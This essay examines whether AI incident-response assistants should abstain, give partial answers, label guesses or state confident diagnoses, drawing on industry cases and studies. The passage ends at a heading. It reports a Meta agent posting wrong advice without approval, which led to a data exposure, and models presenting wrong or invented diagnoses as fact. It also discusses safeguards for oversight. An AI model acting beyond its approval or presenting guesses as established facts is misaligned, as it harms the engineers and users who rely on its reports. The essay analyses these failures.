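# Cautious Incomplete Answers or Confident Guesses from AI Assistants in High-Stakes Operations Work

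## Operations assistants and the ways they can answer under uncertainty

An operations assistant is an AI system that helps engineers find and repair faults in live computer systems. It reads the records those systems generate, along with manuals and notes on past failures, and answers questions such as "Why is checkout failing?" Google runs several for its own services, and Microsoft offers one for its Azure cloud.

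The evidence often fits more than one fault. The assistant can then decline to name a cause, report only what it can establish, offer a guess labeled as a guess, or state the most likely cause as though it were certain. Engineers can reasonably disagree about which response they want, because waiting for a better answer prolongs an outage, while a wrong instruction can cause another outage or expose private data.

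### From alarm to review

A production system is one that real users currently depend on, rather than a test copy. An incident is an unplanned failure or degradation of a production system that people must respond to. It usually begins with an alarm triggered by telemetry, which is the metrics, logs and request traces that a system records about itself. *Incident Management Guide*, a Google primer by Crume, Cepoi and colleagues, recommends basing alarms on symptoms that users feel, such as failed requests, and mostly not on the system's internal behaviour. The on-call engineer, who must respond to the alarm and is often a site reliability engineer (SRE), therefore learns that something is wrong but usually not why.

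*How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) divides the response to an outage into four stages: the alarm, mitigation, the search for the root cause, and a written review. Mitigation stops the harm, for example by undoing a recent release, whether or not anyone knows the cause. The root cause is the fault that set off the incident, rather than a visible symptom, and many incidents have several contributing causes. Engineers new to the job tend to look for the cause first. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter on diagnosing live systems, advises them to ignore that instinct and get the system working as well as it can.

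Diagnosis involves repeatedly forming and testing hypotheses, and a plausible but wrong hypothesis can survive for quite a while. Google gives the example of a customer's application that had slowed down nearly tenfold. A developer noticed that the slowdown coincided with a rise in one kind of database call, which often points to a missing index. Engineers then ruled out that explanation when they found that images, which never touched the database, were also slow. The customer had a launch the following week, so the team recommended more powerful machines and postponed the investigation. The cause turned out to be an old bug in the application's access controls. A security scanner had triggered it thousands of times, creating stray objects that the application then checked on every request. An assistant asked for the cause early on would have had reasonable evidence for the wrong answer,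 a missing index.

Assistants now take part at every stage. *AI in SRE*, a Google white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes a system called AI Alert that intercepts an alarm before it reaches a person. In about two minutes, it searches monitoring data, logs, recent changes and past incidents, then attaches its findings to the alarm with links to the data. Its designers want it to provide verifiable facts more than speculation, though it may also suggest causes. Another Google tool, Incident Hypothesis, gives the engineer a single credible lead on the cause and steps for checking it. In an A/B test at Google, this tool cut the average time to mitigation by 10%. *AI in SRE* does not report how often the lead was wrong, or what engineers did when it was.

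Carlesso and Medrano Llamas illustrate mitigation with a simulated outage. The assistant, a command-line tool running on Google's Gemini models, recommends restarting the failing program. The engineer agrees, but the restart fails. The assistant then finds that other programs on the same cluster are healthy, which suggests the fault is in the program's own code or settings rather than the cluster. It traces the fault to a recent configuration change in under two minutes. Because this is a company's demonstration of its own product, it shows how the engineer and assistant divide the work but not how often a first suggestion fails.

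Once the incident no longer affects users, the team writes a postmortem, a review of what went wrong that doesn't blame individuals. The same Gemini tool gathers the timeline and drafts the document. Malesevic and Heiser's *AI in SRE*, a shorter companion to the white paper, adds that Google's agents also write handover notes for engineers joining an incident. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas want to feed old postmortems back to the model, which could turn a seemingly harmless mistake about the cause of one outage into bad advice during a later one.

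### Advice and action

Some assistants only advise, while others change the production system themselves. Papapanagiotou and colleagues grade Google's tools from level 0, where people do everything, to level 4, where the system manages a whole incident. At level 1 the system investigates and makes suggestions, and a person decides and acts. At level 2 the system makes the change after a person approves it, and at level 3 it acts alone in well-defined situations. Microsoft's *Run Modes*, part of the documentation for its Azure agent, describes a simpler scheme. In review mode the agent proposes an action and the user approves or denies it, while in autonomous mode the agent acts at once and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends review mode for production incidents and autonomous mode for test environments.

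The wording of an answer matters most when the assistant only advises, because a person must act on the answer before it affects the production system, and good wording can help that person notice a mistake. An engineer who approves a proposed change is in a similar position, since they still have to judge the assistant's reasons. Once the system acts alone, careful phrasing protects nobody, and safety depends on limits to what the system can do, such as mandatory dry runs and caps on how fast it can make changes.

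### One alarm, five replies

Suppose that at 14:02 an online shop installs a new version of its checkout software on half of its servers. At 14:06 the share of failed checkouts jumps from 0.2% to 6%, and an alarm goes off. The assistant can see that the failed requests time out while waiting for the payment service, which another team runs. Customer traffic and the shop's database look normal. The assistant cannot read the payment service's telemetry, and the error counts it can see don't separate servers on the old version from those on the new one.

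The new version may be calling the payment service incorrectly, or the payment service may have coincidentally slowed down on its own around the time of the release. The timing suggests the release is the cause, and Google recommends recent changes as a productive place to start looking, but it also warns that false correlations mislead engineers.

A confident answer states one cause as fact: "The 14:02 release broke checkout's calls to the payment service. Roll it back." This may well be right, but the engineer can't tell from it that the payment service hasn't been ruled out as the cause.

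A hedged answer softens its verbs to signal doubt but doesn't say what the doubt rests on. For example, an assistant might write, "The 14:02 release may have broken checkout's calls to the payment service. You might consider rolling it back." The engineer learns that the answer could be wrong but gets no help in checking it, and can't tell from "may" whether the explanation is nearly certain or only 50% likely.

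A labelled guess is as specific as the confident answer, but it says that it is unconfirmed, gives its evidence and includes a way to check it: "Unconfirmed: the 14:02 release broke checkout's calls to the payment service. Errors began four minutes after the release, and the failures are all timeouts on those calls. A slow payment service would look the same. Comparing failure rates on servers running the old and new versions would help check this. If the rates are the same, the release is not the cause."

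In a partial answer, the assistant reports what it has established, what it has ruled out, and what is still unknown, without naming a cause: "Checkout failures rose from 0.2% to 6% at 14:06. The failed requests are timing out on the payment service. Traffic and the shop's database are normal, so neither explains the errors. I don't yet know whether the fault is in the new version or in the payment service."

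The last option is abstention, which means declining to name an answer because the evidence does not support one. For example, an assistant might write, "The available data does not identify the cause." A partial answer also does not name the cause, but it gives the engineer two possible causes and a time, whereas abstention alone adds no information beyond the alarm.

Working tools combine these forms. AI Alert's linked facts are close to a partial answer, and Incident Hypothesis, which gives one lead and steps for checking it, is close to a labelled guess. Papapanagiotou and colleagues also describe AI Operator, an agent that can carry out mitigations. When it cannot identify a root cause, it abstains from a diagnosis, hands the incident to a person and posts its whole investigation history.

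An assistant can also be unsure of the cause but fairly sure of the remedy. Rolling back the checkout release might be sensible even if the release is only moderately likely to be the cause. But the advice to roll back is a separate claim that needs its own evidence, and it can be wrong even when the diagnosis is right. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas point out that a rollback is generally safe but may not be while the service is receiving a configuration change. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that when dozens of changes have gone out in quick succession, a rollback can remove security fixes along with the fault.

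### Calibration, coverage and over-reliance

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If an assistant gives 50 diagnoses at 80% confidence, about 40 of them should be right. If only 25 are, its "80%" means 50%, and an engineer who trusts the number will skip checks that were worth making. Calibration can only be measured over many answers, not from a single outage. A calibrated assistant also isn't necessarily useful. One that always picked one of two equally likely causes and said "50%" would be perfectly calibrated but very little help.

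Coverage is the share of questions that an assistant answers instead of abstaining. Suppose two assistants each face 100 alarms. The first names a cause every time and is right in 70 cases. The second names a cause in 60 cases, so its coverage is 60%, and it is right in 54 of them. The first assistant gives 16 more correct diagnoses but also 24 more wrong ones. Which assistant is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with an incomplete one. A partial answer addresses some of the question but leaves the cause open, so coverage figures are comparable only if scorers count partial answers the same way.

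What the engineer does with a wrong answer also matters. The catch rate is the share of wrong answers that the reader detects before acting on them. Over-reliance is acting on an assistant's wrong answer when available evidence or a check would have shown the error. In the checkout example, suppose the payment service is at fault. The engineer is over-relying on the assistant if they roll back the release without looking at the servers on the old version, which are failing just as often. If every server had already been on the new version and nobody on the payment team had been reachable, the same rollback would have been a reasonable decision, even though it was wrong.

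### Amazon and Meta, March 2026

In March 2026, two large companies acknowledged incidents in which an employee acted on wrong advice from an AI tool. The accounts give few details, and both companies dispute how people have interpreted them.

Amazon's retail website suffered several outages within a week, and the company reviewed them at an operations meeting on 10 March. Amazon confirmed in a public statement that an engineer in one incident had acted on "inaccurate advice" that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. It said that the incidents were unrelated and that none involved AI-written code. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon attributed the most visible outage, which kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices, to "a software code deployment". Amazon's account does not connect that outage to the wiki advice.

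*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that an internal document prepared for a meeting first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months, and that the reference disappeared before the meeting. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president at Amazon, had written that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. Amazon denies that AI-written code caused several outages and says the Financial Times corrected some of its initial assertions.

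Amazon concluded that the cause of the wiki incident "was unrelated to AI" and that its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have. This seems to conflict with the company's admission about the inaccurate advice, but they can both be true if the advice led the engineer to make the error and the missing limits let it do so much damage. Incidents commonly have several contributing causes. Fixing the limits would be worthwhile regardless of who gave the advice, but it would not make future advice from old wiki pages more accurate.

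An employee at Meta asked a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer used an in-house AI agent to analyse it. The agent then posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, according to The Information, which broke the story from internal messages and an incident report. The answer was wrong, and an employee who followed it made a change that let staff see company and user data they had no permission to see. The exposure lasted almost two hours, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), and Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, also citing The Information, adds that Meta's internal report mentioned other, unspecified issues behind the breach.

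Meta confirmed the incident and said that "no user data was mishandled". Its spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, told The Verge that the agent had only given a response, which a human could also have done, and that the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on it had "known better, or did other checks". The agent did overstep by posting the response, but the damage occurred because a person followed its advice. The Verge countered that a human might have tested the answer further before sharing it. In ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, said that the agent had needed no special access to cause a breach, only a human who trusted its output.

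Clayton's remark about other checks in effect accuses the employee of relying too much on the bot, though Meta has not said what those checks were or whether the employee could easily have made them. Clayton also cited a footer disclaimer as a sign that the employee knew the answer came from a bot. As Clayton described it, the disclaimer identified the source of the answer. A labelled guess would also have included the basis for that particular answer and a way to test it. A notice that looks the same under every reply cannot help a reader tell good answers from bad ones.

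Neither public account shows how confidently the assistant worded its advice. The Amazon engineer may have read an unqualified instruction, or a suggestion that mentioned the wiki page and its age. The Meta employee may have skipped past a warning or never received one. These two incidents therefore cannot show why people follow wrong advice, which requires experiments where researchers control the wording.

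## The case for withholding an answer the evidence does not support

The employees at Amazon and Meta acted on advice that turned out to be wrong. One way to prevent this is for an assistant to name a cause only when the evidence supports it, and otherwise to report what it has found and what is missing. The argument for this policy is that engineers cannot filter out a wrong diagnosis, because it reads just like a right one. An engineer who believes it spends scarce time on the wrong part of the system. People also have more reason to keep looking when an answer has a visible gap than when it names the wrong cause.

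### Why readers miss wrong diagnoses

Palacin and Brown (2025), in *Can LLMs replace on call SREs today?*, gave language models the telemetry of a demonstration online shop in which a planted fault made payments fail for customers with "gold" loyalty status. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first reported that the shop was slow because of long calls to the service that switches features on and off, and it recommended three fixes. The delay figures it cited came from connections that normally stay open for a long time and had nothing to do with the fault. When Palacin and Brown told the model that users were having trouble with payments, it found the real cause and again presented a root cause and a list of remedies, with nothing in the layout or tone to distinguish this report from the first.

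Models newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro make fewer such mistakes, but their mistakes are no easier to spot. *Dead Ends or Data Goldmines?* (Kolesnikov, 2025) describes how engineers at the retailer Zalando used language models to analyse thousands of postmortems. A model would sometimes write a "well-structured and authoritative" account of how Amazon's S3 storage service had contributed to an incident when the postmortem only mentioned S3 in passing. Claude Sonnet 4 still made such errors at a rate of about 10%, even after the team had written prompts specifically to prevent them.

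In the talk *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, Reed, an incident manager at the financial company Chime, points out that "I think we should do this" can express conviction or doubt, depending on how a colleague says it. Text from an assistant lacks that cue. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) published an account of a 2026 meeting of senior SREs in Bengaluru, which similarly concludes that an agent working from fragmented information "plausibly fails" and that such errors survive review.

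### Attention and the end of the search

Engineers are already prone to fixation, which means pursuing one hypothesis even when it leads nowhere. Surfing Complexity's *Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management* (2026), a post by the engineer Lorin Hochstein, says the usual defence is to involve several people with different perspectives, one of whom may ask how the team knows the problem isn't something else. An assistant that posts a single confident diagnosis to the whole team could weaken that defence, because everyone then starts from the same idea.

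A false lead can delay even an expert team working without AI. When a large part of Cloudflare's network failed on 18 November 2025, its engineers first suspected an attack that was flooding the network with traffic. Computer Weekly reports that they suspected this because the company's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, happened to go down as well, and because the network seemed to recover briefly. The real cause, according to Cloudflare (2025), was an internal file that had grown too large for the software reading it. The engineers took two and a half hours to pinpoint the file, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* notes that they spent part of the outage gathering details of the supposed attack.

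A wrong answer does more damage when it implies that no work is left. Grafana Labs' *Knowledge Graph as context for LLMs* (2026) replays an incident in which a customer of the monitoring company began putting large blocks of data into a field that Grafana indexes for searching. The index outgrew its servers' memory, the servers crashed about every 48 minutes, and searches slowed down. The larger index also made the customer's own searches use more computing resources, so when the alarm went off, the most conspicuous thing in the telemetry was a large number of heavy queries. Claude Opus 4.8 investigated the incident 16 times using raw telemetry. In ten runs it blamed the queries and concluded that the system was recovering and needed no repair. It found the true cause once. An engineer who accepted the usual answer would have closed the incident while the field was still filling the index,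 whereas an answer of "I don't yet know why these queries are slow" would have kept the incident open.

But Grafana graded the model's answers, not what engineers did with them. The nearest evidence about behaviour comes from medicine. Reed describes a 2025 study by the safety researcher David Woods and colleagues, in which nurses worked with and without AI predictions. When the predictions were most accurate, nurses performed 53% to 67% better with them than without. When the predictions were most misleading, nurses performed 96% to 120% worse. Outcomes held up better when nurses saw the AI's explanation without its recommendation. That fits the case for reporting findings and leaving out an unsupported conclusion, although it doesn't show that on-call engineers would respond the same way.

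### Palcuie's lost cache

Alex Palcuie's job at Anthropic is to keep Claude running. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk at QCon London in March 2026, Palcuie described a type of outage that Claude repeatedly misdiagnosed. Understanding the mistake requires some knowledge of how Claude's servers work.

A language model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. For every token, the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which it uses again when it produces later tokens. These numbers don't change, so the servers save them in a key-value cache. Without the cache, the model would have to reprocess the entire text for each new token.

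A server first processes the whole prompt in one pass and fills the cache. This stage, called prefill, needs a lot of computing power. The server then uses the cache to generate the reply token by token. The cache can take up gigabytes and is easy to break. If the servers lose it, they have to prefill many prompts again on top of their normal work, and they don't have the computing power to spare.

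In Palcuie's graph of such an outage, requests roughly double when errors appear, and later both fall together. The lost cache causes both increases. The extra requests are presumably repeated prefill work, not new demand from customers.

Whenever Palcuie asked Claude about the graph, it answered that request volume had increased, that this was a capacity problem, and that more servers would fix it. The mistake is understandable, because traffic surges often overload servers and would produce the same two lines. The answer is also partly right, since the servers are short of computing power, but they are short because the cache was lost. More servers might relieve the shortage for a while, but the engineers adding them would not be finding out what broke the cache or whether they could salvage it.

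Palcuie has corrected Claude on this six or seven times. Adding the lesson to Claude's standing instructions helps with this particular outage, but Palcuie expects Claude to confuse correlation with causation again in "the other 99 situations". An engineer who has seen the outage many times can dismiss the capacity theory, but Palcuie says a new colleague would be swayed by it immediately. This is a judgement from experience rather than a test result, though Palcuie works for the company that makes Claude and has little reason to exaggerate its faults. If Palcuie is right, the engineers who depend most on the assistant are also the least able to reject its mistakes.

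### What Claude could have reported

The assistant could have withheld the capacity diagnosis and still given Palcuie a useful partial answer about the same graph: "Prefill requests doubled at 14:20, just as errors began. Customers may be sending more requests, or the servers may be reprocessing prompts after losing their cache. I can't tell which from this graph. I have not yet compared it with traffic at the edge servers, where customers' requests first arrive, or with the share of prompts whose saved work is still in the cache."

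A new colleague who read this would learn that a lost cache is possible and which two measurements to check. If traffic at the edge is flat, customers are not causing the surge, but if it has doubled too, the capacity theory becomes much more likely. Palcuie considers Claude "superhuman" at gathering signals from a system, so it could often take these measurements itself. Claude could then give the partial answer as an interim report and name a cause a minute or two later, once it had evidence.

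Some teams use report formats that include a place to record gaps. The software company Elastic has published a template in which the agent marks each hypothesis as under investigation, dismissed or confirmed, gives a reason, and lists any gaps in a separate field. For postmortems, Palcuie's team tells Claude to insert a to-do for a human wherever it is uncertain. The document is not official until people have resolved every to-do.

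An assistant can only list the gaps it can detect. *Shift-AI* (Aires, 2026), an account from an engineering team at Mercedes-Benz.io, describes an agent that produced a plausible investigation of one service when the fault was in another that the first had recently begun to depend on. The agent had no record of this dependency, so it could not have reported it as unexplored. Aires recommends explicit checks for missing context and for evidence against each hypothesis. It would also help if the assistant listed the services it had examined, because a colleague who knew about the new dependency could then notice the omission.

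Withholding a diagnosis also does not have to delay mitigation. When Claude lists recent changes and says it has found the root cause, Palcuie treats the result as "three possible issues" that need more work. But if one of the changes is easy to roll back, Palcuie advises rolling it back and seeing whether the errors fall.

### What caution costs

The most obvious objection to withholding an answer is delay. Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses* describes an incident where the company's assistant found the root cause in eight minutes, 20 minutes before its on-call engineers did. Zhou and Zhang (2026) report in *How We Debug 1000s of Databases with AI* that an assistant they helped build at Databricks cut investigation time by up to 90%. Both companies are describing their own tools, and the 90% figure is the best case. Still, Aires, who has no such product to sell, also values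 how quickly an agent can reach a credible first hypothesis. An assistant that waits until it is certain loses some of that speed while the outage is still affecting users.

Caution can also lose leads that a person would have missed. On New Year's Eve, Palcuie asked Claude about a rise in server errors. Claude traced them to a bug in image processing, then noticed that the failing requests it examined each contained exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts were sending such requests. They belonged to a batch of roughly 4,000 accounts that shared an email template, and most of the batch had never sent anything. Claude told Palcuie to stop looking at the errors because this was fraud. Without Claude, Palcuie would have filed a bug report and not alerted the account abuse team.

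Engineers may also stop consulting an assistant that rarely commits to a diagnosis. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* tested models on 59 simulated incidents in May 2026, and the best model at the time scored 47%. With accuracy at that level, a strict policy of withholding unsupported answers would leave many alarms without a diagnosis. Letting the assistant investigate for longer would not necessarily help. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took an average of 83 steps per incident and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 took 31 and scored 46%. Models that investigated at great length tended to list symptoms among the causes.

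These objections are strong against an assistant that abstains by habit. A better version of the position is that the assistant should name a cause when its evidence favours that cause over the alternatives, and otherwise give a partial answer. Claude's fraud finding would meet this standard, because each query narrowed the possibilities and the pattern of accounts was hard to explain innocently. The capacity diagnosis would not, because it relied on one graph that fitted two explanations.

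Grafana's replay of the index incident shows why the decision to name a cause should depend on the available evidence, not on the model. When the same model had access to a map of how the company's services depend on one another, it found the right cause in 15 of 16 runs, up from one. Grafana sells the map and chose a favorable incident, so the gain may not be as large in other outages. But forbidding the assistant to name causes would have lost those 15 correct answers, and requiring it to name them would have produced the ten false reassurances. *The hard part of AI root cause analysis is no longer the model* (Sivko, 2026), a post on the blog of the monitoring company Coroot, similarly describes reasoning about evidence as now easier than getting the right evidence to the model. According to Augment Code, Meta's tool for tracing incidents to code changes already withholds low-confidence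 answers to avoid misleading engineers.

Getting an assistant to abstain at the right moments is difficult. Zalando's instructions for summarising postmortems prohibited guesses and assumptions and required the model to flag anything unclear. Its classification prompts also prohibited inference, but the model still made false attributions. Palcuie says Claude can mark its own uncertain passages, but imperfectly.

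Ordinary software can catch some unsupported answers without relying on the model's judgement. Grafana once accidentally ran an older model with no access to data, and the model presented a confident analysis of queries and results it had made up. A program that checked whether any query had actually run could have blocked that report. The same check would not have blocked Claude's capacity diagnosis, because the graph was real and the two lines did rise together. To catch that mistake, the assistant or a second reviewer would have had to consider what else could make both lines rise.

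## The case for an immediate best guess with safeguards on actions

Under the opposite policy, the assistant names the most likely cause at once. Supporters accept that some of its diagnoses will be wrong and would limit the damage by having people review changes, releasing to a few servers at a time, giving the assistant narrow permissions, and making its actions easy for engineers to undo. Amazon reasoned similarly about its March incident when it blamed missing limits for the spread of an engineer's error.

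### What speed is worth

Outages are expensive. Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis 2026* reports a survey in which 20% of data-centre outages cost more than $1 million and another 37% cost between $100,000 and $1 million. The figures are estimates from 94 respondents and cover outages caused by power failures, which no software assistant could have shortened. According to Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, Google measures the harm in "Bad Customer Minutes" and typically gives its engineers five minutes just to acknowledge an alarm.

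An early guess can save time even when it is wrong, if it can be tested quickly. In Google's simulated outage, the failed restart led the assistant to notice that only one program in the cluster was failing. An engineer with a list of neutral findings would still have had to choose something to try.

It is hard to say how much of the time saved comes from the guess itself. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that dashboards built by AI for each incident cut the average time to mitigation by about 44%. But much of the dashboards' work is gathering and sorting evidence, which an assistant could do without naming a cause. The 10% gain from Google's Incident Hypothesis tool is probably a closer measure of the guess's effect, because that tool mainly supplies a lead.

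Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes Claude as the first responder for the system that builds and tests the company's code. The median wait for Claude's first analysis is 14 minutes, and its quickest reports identify the root cause within four minutes. Anthropic, which sells this tool, acknowledges that Claude is sometimes wrong at first but gives no error rate.

### The fraud behind the errors

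Palcuie's New Year's Eve investigation, in which Claude traced a rise in server errors to fraudulent accounts, is a good example of what a blunt answer can achieve. Palcuie had written Claude a guide to how requests move through Anthropic's systems, and another file explained where the company keeps its data.

Claude found the fault in the image-processing code within seconds. This was already a respectable diagnosis, but the code had been live for weeks and nobody had triggered the fault until that night.

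Claude next examined the failing requests, which had 22 images each, and then the roughly 200 accounts sending them. Those accounts belonged to a batch of about 4,000 that had signed up at nine a minute, and the rest of the batch had been dormant since 28 December.

Palcuie was struck that Claude flatly called this fraud, rather than just calling the accounts suspicious or worth flagging. A bug report about some odd accounts might have waited until January.

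Acting on the answer also risked little, since a colleague would have lost only part of an evening if Claude had been wrong. If Claude had been able to ban all 4,000 accounts itself, the same mistake could have locked out real customers.

However, the story is a better argument for persistence than for answering immediately. Claude's first plausible explanation was a bug in image processing, and it found the fraud only because it kept investigating.

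### Undoing the suspect change

Palcuie's team keeps a record of major changes across the company, so Claude can quickly list those that coincide with an incident. Palcuie advises rolling back a suspect release and watching the errors, because this is often faster than establishing whether the release caused the incident. But Palcuie stresses that this depends on rollbacks being easy, which is a big "if".

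An example from Anthropic comes close to the ideal case. At 10 pm, an engineer learned that about 44 tests on a new service weren't running. Claude found that they had disappeared that morning, when someone turned on a feature flag, a switch that activates code without a new release. It judged that turning the flag off would be safe, and a colleague did so. Three minutes later, Claude confirmed that the rules that skipped the tests were gone and the error rate was back to normal.

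### Tane's proposal and Hochstein's reply

Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, would make agents the first responders to every alarm and "give them a tool to page a human". Tane argues that companies designed alarm thresholds and on-call rotas to ration human attention, but agents can now monitor systems too. Agents could check far more warning signs than people do, dismiss false alarms and investigate several hypotheses at once. They would fix what they could and page an engineer only when stuck, with the evidence already assembled.

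Tane wants each successful investigation to end in a proposed code change, because a summary in a chat channel leaves the work to the engineer. The engineer would read the agent's evidence and approve or reject the change. Tane suggests starting with one noisy alarm and read-only access, then comparing the agent's conclusions with the team's for two weeks. Tane has founded a company, polylane, on this idea. The essay gives no figures on how often agents are right.

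Lorin Hochstein replied the next day in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), which describes on-call agents as control systems, meaning automation that acts on another system to keep it healthy. A control system needs to be complex to handle many different situations, but that complexity makes it harder for people to understand when it fails. He cites the crashes of Air France flight 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX, in which complex control systems behaved unexpectedly.

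Hochstein expects agents to resolve many incidents, but eventually to face a fault they can't handle, try to fix it anyway and make it worse. People will join late and have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have done since. They may even have to counteract agents that are still attempting repairs. Hochstein thinks better models may not help, because their behaviour could become more complex without becoming more human.

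This is a forecast, and Hochstein doesn't claim such an incident has already happened. Hochstein and Tane disagree mainly about whether an agent will detect that it is stuck. If it does, Tane's plan brings in a person with useful evidence, but otherwise the agent's ability to page someone offers little protection.

### Limiting the damage

Google has tried to build safeguards that don't depend on the agent's judgement. Its AI Operator can act alone in minor incidents, but it has to send each action through a separate control program. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, this program performs a dry run, checks that the action relates to an open incident and looks for other actions that might conflict with it. If the risk seems high, a person has to approve the action. Engineers also have a "Red Button" that pauses every agent at once, which would help in the struggle Hochstein describes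 if someone notices the problem in time.

In *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar arrangement on a demonstration social network. They injected five kinds of fault, 100 times each, and asked a model roughly as capable as GPT-4 to repair them. When the model's repairs ran directly, the network recovered in 64% of trials, but the share of previously unaffected services that got worse was 25.6%. Restricting the model to five types of action, such as restarting a service or undoing a configuration change, reduced that share to 14.2%.

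The full system, GuardedAct, also tries each action on a simulated copy of the network and sends risky ones to a person. It reduced the damage to 5.2% and raised recovery to 87.4%. Recovery took an average of 61 seconds, compared with 60 for direct repairs. But GuardedAct sent 35% of actions to people, and that average leaves little time for anyone to read and approve them, so the delay in a real company would probably be longer.

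GuardedAct decides which actions to run automatically by calculating

score = 1 − (B / B_max) × (1 − r)

where B is the damage the simulation predicts, B_max is the most damage predicted for any action under consideration, and r is how easily engineers can undo that type of action, from 0 to 1. Actions that score at least 0.6 run without approval. Cai and colleagues set r at 0.1 for a restart, so a restart with half the maximum predicted damage scores 0.55 and goes to a person. For undoing a configuration change, r is 0.9. Such an action can never score below 0.9, so it always runs automatically, however much damage the simulation predicts.

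### Which actions are reversible

This places a lot of trust in rollbacks. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for truly restoring a system. Someone must have recorded its earlier state in full, whoever is undoing the action must be able to restore that state alone, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. The data exposure at Meta shows why it matters whether anyone saw the change. The company could withdraw the permissions, but it couldn't make staff forget what they had read.

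Undoing an action can also destroy later work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent created a database table and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo this made the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted, but it also erased the new row.

People don't always agree on what is reversible. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools that AI agents use, on a scale from harmless to impossible to undo. Sufi later reviewed a sample of 150 with an AI's help and gave new ratings to 148. Only 75 of the new ratings matched the draft, and 67 were more severe.

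Rolling back software has similar limits. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of incident response, calls it "a blunt tool" because a release can contain many changes besides the faulty one. Rolling back also doesn't restore all of a system's stored data. When a release triggered an incident, engineers in the study deployed a fix slightly more often than they rolled back.

At Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, a rollback made an incident worse. Knight lost more than $460 million in 2012 from 45 minutes of unwanted trading, or about $10 million a minute. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US financial regulator, a technician had installed new software on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained an old trading function that Knight no longer used, and the new software reused the switch that had once activated it. Orders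 that worked correctly on seven servers therefore set off the old function on the eighth, which kept sending orders to the market long after filling the customers' requests.

While the trading continued, Knight's engineers removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which caused the same orders to trigger the old function there too. No AI was involved, but an assistant that noticed a new release and recommended undoing it would have made the same mistake. Comparing the servers could have shown that only the eighth had the problem.

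### When the reviewer is misled

Human review helps only if the reviewer can spot the mistake. In Tane's scheme, the agent explains what broke, presents the evidence, proposes a fix and says why it is safe. These all come from one investigation, so an engineer who believes a wrong diagnosis has little reason to reject the fix. A new colleague who accepted Claude's capacity theory about the lost cache would probably approve more servers. A dry run would show that the servers could be added safely, but it wouldn't reveal that the cache was still broken.

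GuardedAct has the same weakness. It takes the diagnosis as given, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that an action aimed at the wrong service can still run automatically if it looks harmless in the simulation.

Sending more decisions to people has its own drawbacks. When Cai and colleagues raised the passing score from 0.3 to 0.9, the rate of harm fell from 12% to below 2%, but the share of actions that needed a person rose from 5% to 80%, and recovery fell from 94% to 65%. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that engineers who must review too much AI-written code will start approving it without properly checking it, and the same could happen with repairs.

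Palcuie worries about what reviewers learn over time. If Claude finds the fault and suggests a rollback that works, the engineer who approved it may learn very little. After a year of such approvals, that engineer could be worse at judging the cases Claude gets wrong.

Google uses separate agents to write and test new code. Teams could similarly check repairs by asking another agent to investigate the telemetry without seeing the original diagnosis. Two agents built on the same model might still make the same mistake.

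### What a rollback proves

Suppose the engineer in the checkout example rolls back the 14:02 release, and the failures stop. The release looks like the cause, but the payment service may simply have recovered around the same time. Such a coincidence is plausible. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that 19.7% of these incidents at Microsoft ended without intervention, while engineers resolved 15.2% with a rollback. A rollback also usually restarts the software, which can temporarily clear an unrelated fault such as a memory leak. A team that closes the investigation once the failures stop may face the same outage a few days later.

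If the errors continue after a rollback, the release could still have caused them, and the engineer might wrongly rule it out. Some overloads persist after their trigger is gone, which engineers call metastable failure. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives the example of a service that nominally handles 300 requests a second. It slows down so much that customers' software stops waiting and resends each request. The retries turn 280 requests a second into 560, which keeps the service overloaded. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) calls such failures rare in general but surprisingly common in widely reported cloud outages.

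A staged rollback provides better evidence. The shop could restore the old version on some of the updated servers and leave the others alone for a few minutes. If failures drop only on the restored servers, the release is probably at fault. If they drop everywhere, something else may have changed, although the same result could occur if the release had been overloading the payment service. The drawback is a few more minutes of failed checkouts on the remaining servers.

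### Safeguards and the wording of answers

Narrow permissions, dry runs and staged changes work just as well when the assistant gives a partial answer or a labelled guess. They make wrong guesses less dangerous, but they don't justify presenting a guess as a fact. The time saved by doing so would have to justify it.

Safeguards on actions also can't protect an engineer from wasting an hour on a false lead, or from doing nothing when the system needs repair. In ten of Grafana's replays, Claude wrongly concluded that the system was recovering and proposed no repair, so a safeguard had no action to stop.

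## The case for a labelled guess with evidence and a next check

A labelled guess is a compromise between withholding a diagnosis and stating it as fact. In a full labelled guess, the assistant gives the most likely cause straight away but separates what it observed from what it inferred and what it is only speculating about. It also states its confidence, names the strongest alternative explanation and gives the easiest check that would distinguish between the two.

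### A database alarm at 03:40

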